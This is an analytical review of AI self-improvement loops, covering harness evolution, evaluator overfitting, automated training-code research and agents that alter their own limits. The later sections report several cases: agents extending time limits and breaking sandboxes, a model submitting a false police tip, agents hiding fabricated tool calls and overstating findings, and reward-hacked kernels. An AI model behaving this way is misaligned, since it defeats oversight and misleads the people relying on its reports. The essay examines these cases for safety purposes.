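The gains over the first agent are real and carry over to new tasks, but the comparison with the human-built agent is less impressive than it looks. The final agent is far ahead of the human-built one on ALE-Bench and the weather task and roughly level with it on the other two tasks. On ALE-Bench, even the crude first agent matched the human-built one, which suggests that the human-built agent is a weak baseline there. The weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent, although both evolved agents found the same kind of improvement in every run and the other two agents found it at most once.

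The new harness also helped other models. With $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash in the final harness scored 1858 on ALE-Bench, more than the much stronger Claude Fable 5 in the first harness (1796). On MLE-Bench, the new harness did not measurably improve Fable 5's score.

Reward hacking also fell. To measure it, the researchers had the agents write GPU kernels, the low-level routines that run on AI chips. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then inserted the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster by itself but, in training, crashed or lost over half of that speedup. The rate was 55% for the first agent, 39% after step 47 and 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

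With 38 cases, those percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases, so the final agent's lead over the human-built one is three cases. The measure also doesn't distinguish cheating from a legitimate kernel that happens to work better in the test than in the real program. The loop selected agents whose solutions held up on unseen data, which is closely related to selecting for less reward hacking, though nobody did that directly. I expect this selection to account for some of the drop, but the experiment doesn't isolate a cause.

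### Overfitting to the evaluator

About a quarter of the working rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public scores. A loop without private scores might have kept them. Such rewrites overfit, meaning that they improve results on the tasks that guide the search but not on others.

In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) trace it to three causes. An edit can encode peculiarities of the tasks, score well by luck, or add bulk that raises the score without making the agent better in general. These edits accumulate because every round learns from the same tasks. Their method, regularized recursive self-improvement, lets the loop edit any part of the harness but limits how much it can change at once and which edits it can keep.

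The number of separate edits allowed in one proposal shrinks over the run:

$$b_t = b_{\min} + (b_{\max}-b_{\min})\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\pi t/T)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the current round, $T$ is the total number of rounds, and the loop converts the result to a whole number. With a maximum of five edits and a minimum of one, the budget would be three at the halfway point. The loop can try several changes together in early rounds, and the smaller budget in later rounds makes it easier to tell which change made the difference. The model that proposes edits also receives a record of the changes tried in earlier rounds and whether they worked.

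Before any testing, a second model reads each proposal and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other logic specific to the benchmark. The surviving proposals then face a test of score and cost. The researchers first run the unchanged harness several times to learn how much its score varies by chance. A new version may not fall below the best score so far by more than that margin. If its gain exceeds the margin, its extra cost must also satisfy

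$$\Delta C \le \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta S$$

where $\Delta S$ is the gain in score and $\Delta C$ the relative increase in tokens. The constants set how much extra cost is acceptable for a negligible gain and how much more each additional point justifies. Parts of the harness that go several rounds without contributing a gain become candidates for deletion.

Xia and colleagues evolved a harness for Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 legal tasks and then tested it on three other benchmarks of professional work.

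| Harness | Score on the tasks that guided the search | Average on three unseen benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Unrestricted loop | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The unrestricted loop does better on the tasks it learned from but loses most of its gain on other tasks. Two of four earlier methods scored below the starting harness on the unseen benchmarks. Both halves of RRSI seem to matter, since the average on the unseen benchmarks fell to 41.9 without the limits on proposals and 41.0 without the limits on acceptance. RRSI uses 55% more tokens than the starting harness, so some of its gain comes from extra computation.

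In other fields, RRSI gained more on the tasks that guided the search than on unseen ones. With Claude Opus 4.8, a separate search guided by Terminal-Bench 2.1 produced a harness that gained 6.0 points on that benchmark and 1.8 on the unseen SWE-bench Verified. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gains were 14.1 and 2.2 points. In engineering design, the gains were 4.9 points on the guiding tasks and 4.3 on an unseen benchmark. The abstract gives 4.3 as the largest gain on unseen benchmarks, but the results include a gain of 4.7 on JobBench, an office-work benchmark.

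A loop can also overfit to a defect in the scoring. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop that rewrote a model's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to those of experts. One rewrite replaced the entire rating guide with a placeholder. The model stopped producing usable ratings, and the scoring program silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for each one. Those 3s happened to be closer to the experts' ratings than the original ratings were, reducing the average error from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop therefore promoted the rewrite, and a person noticed the problem afterwards.

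### Most of the cost is checking

Wahi also recorded token use for one full run on a suite of 100 contract-review cases. Diagnosing the failures, drafting an edit and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens. Running the suite took about 45 million, or 3,000 times as many. Wahi treats the ratio from this single run as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Other loops are less extreme. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) reports spending $256 on analyzing results and writing edits, and $3,667 on running the agent. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), which evolves agents together with their evaluators, validation used 65–69% of the tokens in one set of runs, and proposing changes used 18–23%. The balance depends largely on how long a task takes. *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) found the reverse on a set of mathematics problems, where an existing method,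 Meta-Harness, used 69 million tokens to write harnesses and 11 million to solve the problems.

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) examine in *The RSI Tax* whether self-improvement is worth the tokens it uses. They define the tax as all tokens used for self-improvement, including failed attempts, and add it to the tokens used for the actual work. They gave agents one series of 105 software tasks and another of 89 command-line tasks, and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. They compared a very simple method with three that search for better harnesses or skills. In the simple method, the model revises a note of at most 2,048 tokens after every four tasks, based on its failures, and never tests whether the note helps. The table combines results from both series and two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna.

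| Method | Mean accuracy | Total tokens (millions) | Verification as a share of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 54.5% | 932 | – |
| Simple notes | 59.2% | 951 | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2,553 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3,036 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 55.0% | 2,727 | 93.6% |

The notes matched or beat all three search methods in every setting, using 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average. Between 24% and 53% of the search methods' overhead went to harnesses or skills that no later task used.

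This setup disadvantages the search methods. They had to judge each change on the last two or four tasks, whereas Xia and colleagues used 120, and on the software series everything learned was reset after 15 tasks. Each setting was also run only once. A search that uses many tokens can still save tokens overall if its result stays in use long enough, and Shah and Kathrotia suggest calculating the break-even point. On the command-line tasks with DeepSeek, Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens on improvement, and its agent then used about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than the agent with notes. At that rate, it would take about 1,700 tasks to save as many tokens as the improvement used, but the series had only 89.

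### Do later rounds come faster?

In the main AIDE² run, the first two accepted rewrites took six attempts, the next five took 79, and the last 14 attempts produced none. The later rewrites also brought smaller gains outside the loop. Between steps 47 and 85, the agent improved clearly on ALE-Bench but hardly changed on the other three benchmarks.

A slowdown like this would appear even if the agents' grades were random. If 100 agents got their grades by chance from the same distribution, the second would have a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. On average, that gives about four new records after the first agent, most of them early. The three AIDE² runs had seven, four and two. The final agent is better than the first, but the number of accepted rewrites is no evidence that each one made the next easier to find.

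Timing also can't show whether the improver is poor or the remaining work is harder. *Hyperagents* (2026) therefore measures an improver by the largest gain it can achieve from a given starting agent within a fixed number of attempts. Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar comparison, which they call the ignition test. In three runs, the agent from step 47 improved itself for 50 steps. In three more, the human-built agent improved the same starting agent. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The runs with the evolved agent got close to their final level after roughly 20 steps, and those with the human-built agent after roughly 40. This difference would be a sign of compounding if it held up, but with three runs each, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

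*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a system can improve its own procedure for making improvements. In the paper's system, a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, improves itself by producing training data, editing its harness and adjusting its weights. After the first round, the system also rewrote its improvement procedure. The researchers then ran the second round twice from the same point and with the same budget, once with each procedure. The old procedure added 4.9 points on average across four benchmarks, and the rewritten one added 7.2.

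Even so, the gains shrank from 7.2 points in the second round to 1.4 in the fifth with continued rewriting of the procedure, and from 4.9 to 0.7 without it. The average score with rewriting ended at only about 66%, so the model had not simply run out of tasks to solve. Six frontier models with fixed weights, which improved only their training records and harnesses, showed the same decline on Terminal-Bench 2.1, gaining 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points in three successive rounds. The share of remaining failures that each round eliminated also fell, from more than a third to 22% and then 12%.

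Tan and colleagues call this compounding because the gains add up. It doesn't meet the stricter standard, under which each round of improvement must make the next one easier or larger. Later rounds came more slowly, and a better improver only reduced this slowdown. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that research agents have not yet turned progress on their tasks into sustained gains in how they improve.

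One likely reason is that the agent makes the easy repairs first. Another is that the evaluator is fixed. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that progress slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a given test can distinguish.

The cost of verification also limits how much a better improver can speed up the loop. If verification makes up 74.8% of the cost of a round, eliminating the cost of writing proposals would reduce the total by a factor of only 1.34. If it makes up 93.6%, the factor is 1.07. To speed up the loop much more than that, a better improver would have to achieve each gain with fewer tests.

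## Agents that rewrite training code

While an edit to a harness affects only the agents that run in it, an edit to training code affects the weights of every model the code later trains, and therefore every product built on those models. Undoing such an edit can mean retraining a model. Nearly all the loops described so far did not change the weights, so they are weak evidence about what happens when AI changes the process that produces its successor.

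Some edits only speed up training, which produces the same model sooner or allows a longer training run for the same money. Other edits change what the model learns, for instance by replacing the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's weights based on its errors. An agent can time a routine in seconds, but to judge an optimizer it has to train at least one model with it, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

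### A 23% faster kernel and a 1% saving

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an early example of an agent that makes training cheaper (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators run and score each version, and a database supplies promising earlier versions for the next round of prompts.

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. A chip multiplies large matrices in pieces called tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the neighboring operations. Engineers either search for a good size whenever the shapes change or write a general rule by hand. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule for this kernel. According to the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, the researchers collected matrix shapes from real use, had the agent minimize running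 time on half of them, and kept the other half to test whether the rule generalized. The agent could change only how the kernel divides the work, so a bad rule could slow the kernel but not make its results wrong.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. Amdahl's law explains the difference. If one part of a job takes up a share $p$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the total time falls by

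$$p\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 18.7% less time. For this to cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3% of it. In a 100-day training run, that would be 5.3 days, of which the new rule saves one. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save only 5.3 days. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1% each.

The engineering time saved may matter more than the 1%. DeepMind reports that a few days of automated experiments replaced weeks of expert work, and the white paper says this work usually takes several months.

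AlphaEvolve had more freedom in another project, where it edited compiler-generated code and made a kernel for running a finished model 32% faster. Edits to this code could make the kernel give wrong results, so the system compared every version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

DeepMind points out that AlphaEvolve helped train the models that underlie it. People chose the kernel and how to measure improvement, Gemini wrote the changes, the changes were tested by timing them on real chips, and people deployed the best version. The saving carries over to later Gemini models. But training a model in 1% less time doesn't make it better at writing kernels unless Google uses the saved time for more training, and even then the effect would be tiny.

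### From 100 experiments a night to 10,000 runs

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *autoresearch*, a loop small enough to run on a single GPU. Karpathy (2026) describes an agent that edits one file, containing the model's design, the optimizer and the training procedure. The agent trains a small language model for five minutes, checks the score, keeps or discards the edit, and starts again. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of text it has not trained on, so lower is better. The loop can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

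The agent may not change the data, the evaluation code or the time limit, and a person writes its instructions. The time limit makes very different edits comparable, but it also favors whatever learns fastest in five minutes on that particular GPU over changes that help only in longer training.

SkyPilot, whose software runs computing jobs on clusters, gave the same loop 16 GPUs. In eight hours, Claude Code ran about 910 experiments and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974, a drop of just under 3%. The extra GPUs also let it test six model widths at once and see the trend, or try combinations of settings that a one-at-a-time search would miss.

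The company Prime Intellect ran a loop of this kind on a larger scale with a different task, the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Codex, with GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.7, made about 10,000 training runs using 14,000 GPU-hours. In the version of the contest used here, the organizers fix the model's architecture, the data and the target error. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the initial weights and related settings, and the winner reaches the target in the fewest training steps.

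Claude Code reached it in 2,930 steps, a 2% improvement on the human record of 2,990. The evaluation organization METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the nanoGPT speedrun takes very roughly $2,500 of human labor. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the agents' computing would cost $28,000. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the agents also had to repeat progress that people had already made, and METR's figure leaves out the computing that people used. Still, they give little reason to think the agents were cheap.

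The agents were not fully autonomous. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or was stuck on one method. Claude Code also kept stopping to ask for directions and sat idle for about 22 hours in its first run, despite instructions to keep going. The agents' best results relied heavily on methods that human contestants had posted publicly, some during the same two weeks. When the researchers required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

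For its follow-up, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect cut off internet access and made 153 runs with 18 models. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record in August 2026 was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap, while Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9%. To claim a record, an agent had to submit its recipe to a program it could not edit. The program trained the model eight times and accepted the record only if luck alone would produce such a margin no more than about once in a thousand tries.

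Most models came up with the same ideas, but the stronger ones tested them more carefully. They reran experiments with borderline results before judging them, retried failed ideas after the training recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or concluded that an idea didn't work when the problem was a bug in their own code. No run produced a fundamentally new method.

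The exact percentages are less certain than the ranking of the best and worst models. Prime Intellect usually started three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, and two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day. Newer models' training data may also have included more of the relevant papers.

An automatic monitor found no cheating in hundreds of reports, but agents don't always behave so well on such tasks. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, in which Fable 5 stood out both for its speed and for exploiting gaps in the rules.

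### Anthropic's training-speed test

Anthropic gives every new model the same task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

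Anthropic warns that the 52x speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not mean real training would run 52 times as fast. The new code needs less than 2% of the original time, so the original must have wasted nearly all of it. Google's engineers had already tuned the Gemini kernel, so a 23% speedup there was a good result.

Anthropic considers it more informative to compare models with each other and with a person on the same task. Even these comparisons need care, because speedups multiply. A 52x speedup is a little less than three successive quadruplings, and nobody knows how long a person would need for the second and third. The test does show that in a year Claude went from slightly below what a person achieves in a day's work to far above it.

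A better model speeds up a person's work by much less than one might expect from these multiples. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot was small and measured people working with AI, not AI working alone.

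### An open problem with a score

In the training-speed test, the kind of answer needed is known in advance. By contrast, in a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on the open research question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The question matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

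The problem has a natural scale. The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is the performance of the strong model when it trains on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap that it closes:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

For example, if the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a result of 70% recovers half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with one another.

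The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers, and used about $18,000 of computing. At about $22.50 per agent-hour, the extra time was affordable. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but the agents may have found methods that suit the particular small models they worked with. The private data that protected AIDE² from overfitting would not prevent this, because the methods would work on new examples and fail only on a larger model. Catching the problem inside the loop would require testing candidates on large models, so every round would need far more compute.

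### Optimizing a measure and inventing a method

Two experiments gave agents less to build on. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's best effort achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups, which would be a serious problem in a loop where people read only the reports.

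In a July 2026 experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, which Salvaggio cites against the idea of self-improvement, human experts judged whole research projects done by agents. According to MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the experiment came out of CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton. The experts had written the two unpublished papers that supplied the research questions. They rejected both results, although the agents had managed the engineering. Another model in a different harness failed in the same ways.

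A measurable score doesn't by itself explain when agents succeed. Fable 5 had one in both the speedrun, where it closed 81.7% of the gap, and Epoch's test, where it achieved 2% of the gain. The two tasks differ in how an agent can reach a better score. In the speedrun, known techniques and many small adjustments can improve the score a lot, and the effect of each adjustment is visible in the result. A new method often shows no such improvement at first, because an untuned new idea tends to score worse than a well-tuned old one.

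Prime Intellect saw agents have this problem. When they tried a new optimizer, they did not always readjust basic settings such as the learning rate. They also dropped some directions that may have deserved more work. An agent that keeps only changes that raise the score right away will be poor at inventing new methods, even if it is good at optimizing.

People also do more in the successful cases than the division into steps suggests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap in test error between their baseline and the best possible probe. The researchers recommend such systems for problems that can be framed as optimizing one or more numbers. To get a usable number, they built an environment, ran a small search, found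 that results on held-out measures lagged behind the optimized ones, worked out why, and ran the search again.

Anthropic argues that this limitation may matter less than it seems. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, agents could speed up AI development a great deal without good research judgment, while people choose the directions. The argument is plausible for work such as kernels and optimizer settings. But the technique in Epoch's test was an incremental method from a single recent paper, and much of the field's progress consists of methods like it. If agents can't produce these, people will have to supply them as well as the rare big ideas. Epoch has so far tested only one such technique, though, and agents might do better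 on others.

Models' research judgment may also be improving. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Selecting moments where the researcher had chosen badly favored the models, however. On 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

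Companies already let models carry out known training procedures. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna on its own from a fairly underspecified prompt. Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained on large amounts of text into a useful assistant. Although one released model helped produce another, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concludes that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

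### Changing the harness and the weights together

A harness that suits one model may not suit its successor, and a model that learns from its own work learns habits that fit the harness it used. This is a reason to improve the two together, as Tan and colleagues' system did in the previous section.

*HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) proposes a three-stage cycle: build many harnesses for the current model, train the model on what happened in them, and rebuild the harnesses for the changed model. The training stage uses failures as well as successes. In one software task, two harnesses led the same model to different fixes. Both fixes passed the two tests for the bug, but one broke two older tests. Training on such a pair can teach a model that a fix must also keep older tests passing.

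Fan and Huang combined parts of existing harnesses into 64 new ones and ran each once on 100 programming tasks. The starting harness solved 50 tasks and the best new one solved 52, but with so many candidates, that improvement could easily be luck. Twenty-three of the new harnesses solved no tasks. Together, the harnesses solved 79 different tasks, so they produced far more successful examples than any single harness did. Fan and Huang also made 438 training records from 200 attempts on a different benchmark. They did not train a model on these records, so HELIX has completed only the first stage of its cycle and prepared the second.

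*HarnessX* (2026) feeds records of harness experiments into training and reports an average gain of 14.5% over five benchmarks. But that average includes Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose weights are not public, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training the model along with the harness.

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer attempt to separate the two. In the system it describes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the logs of an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b, then decides whether to rewrite the agent's harness or train its weights. Claude also picks the training method. On all three tasks, it started with the harness and switched to the weights when progress stalled.

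| Task | Start | Harness edits only | Harness edits, then weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing a fast GPU kernel | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Hebbar and colleagues conclude that training gives the model knowledge that no harness edit could supply. The kernel result fits this best, since the trained model's kernel ran about 12 times as fast as the best one from harness edits. The noise-removal result doesn't fit it well, because the gain came from two lines of code that round the results to non-negative whole numbers, and a harness could include them. In the legal task, training rewarded the model for its score on the test cases themselves, so 70.1% doesn't measure its performance on unseen cases. The comparison also lacks a version that uses the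 same additional computing for more harness edits.

The improver in SIA never changes, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes every decision and is not itself trained. SIA's loop is therefore less recursive than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, although it modifies more of the agent.

Joint loops also put more optimization pressure on the evaluator. Hebbar and colleagues warn that harness edits and training both optimize for the same fixed score. The harness can drift toward whatever the current model can easily exploit, and the model then trains on data from that harness. The two may score well together but fail when either one changes. Fan and Huang suggest measuring an updated model in the old harness before rebuilding the harness around it, which would at least show which of the two had improved.

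## Agents that alter the limits and tests they run under

As long as the scoring method stays fixed, harness edits and weight updates can raise a score only through the agent's work. An agent that can edit its surroundings can also change the code that computes the score or the limits it runs under.

Suppose an experiment takes three hours and the limit is two. The agent can speed up the code, run a smaller experiment, or change the 2 to a 3. The last option takes one edit and always works. In symbols, let $x$ be the agent's solution, $L$ the limits and $E$ the evaluator. The designer has in mind

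$$\max_{x}\;E_0(x;\,L_0)$$

with the original evaluator $E_0$ and the original limits $L_0$. An agent with access to everything faces a different problem:

$$\max_{x,\,L,\,E}\;E(x;\,L)$$

An agent that can change its limits and test can reach at least as high a score as it could otherwise, because it can still leave them alone. Its highest possible score is usually higher, because loosening a test tends to be easier than doing better work. Developers train language models partly by rewarding solved tasks, and an improvement loop then keeps the edits that score best. Both processes push the agent toward that higher score, even though the model doesn't calculate it when editing a file.

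The problem is older than language models. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 anecdotes of surprising behavior from the work of over 100 researchers. Some systems met their objective as literally written without doing the intended task, and others broke constraints that their developers had taken for granted. Dharna and colleagues argue that today's large models have not solved either problem and can make both worse.

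### The AI Scientist's time limit

In August 2024, Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. When some of its experiments exceeded their time limits, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limits instead of making the experiments faster, according to *The AI Scientist* (2024). In another run, its code relaunched the system, and the number of processes grew until a person stepped in. The system also once saved a copy of the model after every training step, which took up nearly a terabyte.

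The researchers describe their sandboxing as minimal, and the time limit was apparently a value in code that the agent could access. They also saw benefits in the lack of guardrails, because in some runs the agent fixed an error on its own or made plots that the templates did not include.

Later research agents have less room to change their limits. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system that runs each experiment in a container, a separate environment that it deletes afterwards. The container has 8 GB of memory and by default stops after five to ten minutes. It has network access while software and data download, but not while the experiment runs. Because the container enforces the time limit, an agent that raised a limit in its experiment's code would get no extra time.

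### Anthropic's review of October 2026

Agents now also work with browsers and live servers, so they often run into restrictions set by other people. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 9, 2026) sorts such cases into four groups. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

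The review began in July with transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which internet access should have been off. Anthropic then widened it to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and later to less severe behavior. Anthropic is still scanning internal use and training environments. It didn't say how many cases it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so its report doesn't show how common the behavior is (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

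Other figures vary widely with the setup. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, puts the circumvention of restrictions at under 0.01% of completions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. In those tests, the model was asked to hack, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. The rate in ordinary use should be much closer to the low figure. But if a completion is one call to the model, even a rate of 0.01% could mean one case in 100 jobs of 100 calls each.

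According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the October cases are forms of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around the restriction instead of stopping. The AI Scientist also worked around its time limit.

Detection was slow. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and perform them. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a false tip. The tip went to spam and never reached the police, who learned of it when Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days later.

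Anthropic took longer to find a more serious case. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached the company Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents, Fortune (2026) reported. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, from January. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts then found no other case as severe.

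Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It is also changing its training to make the behavior less likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model aggressively probes the test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

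Blocking bad edits matters more in an improvement loop than in a single test. A review that finds a bad edit after 81 days comes too late for a loop like AIDE², whose main run took eight days.

### Authorized, mistaken and defeating edits

An agent may have permission to change the limits it runs under. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes research agents that run studies with human participants. The coding agent sets the time limit for its own programs, since some statistical models take a long time to fit, but it can't exceed a fixed ceiling. The ceiling makes it safe to allow the kind of edit that the AI Scientist made without permission.

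Other edits are plain mistakes, such as the ones that made The AI Scientist fill a disk or launch copies of itself. These bugs can do damage, but they don't raise the agent's score, so a loop that selects for higher scores doesn't favor them.

The edits that matter most for self-improvement are those that defeat the purpose of a limit or test. Extending the time limit did this, because the limit existed to make the agent work within it. The Darwin Gödel Machine also did this when it removed the markers that would have exposed its fabricated tool calls.

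| Kind of edit | Example | Effect on the limit or test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized | Choosing a time limit below a ceiling | It still does its job | Enforce the ceiling |
| Mistaken | Saving a copy after every training step | It may break, with no gain for the agent | Cap resources and fix the bug |
| Defeating | Extending a time limit instead of speeding up the code | It no longer constrains or measures the work | Reject the edit and discard the score |

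These kinds of edit can be hard to tell apart. AIDE²'s patch to its crashing scoring script, for example, repaired the script but also let the code under test affect its own grading. A useful check is to rescore the result with the original evaluator and limits, $E_0(x;L_0)$. If the gain disappears, it came from the edit to the evaluator or limits. AIDE²'s original script would crash again, so a person would first have to repair it independently.

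Rescoring can correct a false result, but it can't recover the computing time an agent used beyond its limit or spare someone from dealing with a false police tip. Evaluation can therefore happen after the run, but limits on resource use and access have to be enforced while the agent acts.

### How much evidence of intent there is

This classification does not cover what the agent was trying to do. One well-supported reply to the alarming cases is that the tasks were poorly specified. If a time limit appears as an ordinary setting in a file that an agent may edit, it is reasonable for the agent to try changing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to perform tasks on random webpages, and someone should have foreseen that some pages would contain forms that matter. In the four incidents Anthropic assessed in September, the prompts did not specify which systems were in scope and contained the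 false statement that the models had no internet access.

Clearer instructions would have prevented some of this. When Anthropic restarted Claude Opus 4.7 from points in its transcript and added clues that nobody had authorized its actions, the model went ahead with them much less often.

But specification doesn't explain everything. In a similar experiment that Anthropic ran with Claude Mythos 5, clearer signs that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, although it more often acknowledged that it might do harm. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. Some of the Darwin machine's agents also removed the markers despite explicit instructions to leave them alone.

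These experiments are better evidence than the model's own account. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic concluded that this belief explained the model's behavior. Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in September. When it showed separate copies of the model the same outputs without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic describes the original model's claim as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

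The real incidents look more like recklessness in pursuit of an assigned goal than a hidden agenda. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. In simulations that Anthropic describes elsewhere, however, models act on motivations of their own, for example by shaping an evaluation against the user's instructions.

For an improvement loop, though, intent matters less than one might think, because the loop can supply the selection that the agent lacks. Suppose each candidate edit has a small chance $p$ of inflating the score by accident. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent candidates does so is

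$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1% and 80 candidates, the number the Darwin machine produced, this comes to 55%. The lucky edit will tend to rank near the top, and the loop will keep it. Wahi's loop promoted an empty rating guide this way, and nobody suspects that the model planned it. Intent would matter for the defense, however, because an agent trying to keep its advantage could look for the next gap, whereas an accidental flaw stays where it is until someone finds it.

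### Keeping the evaluator and the limits out of reach

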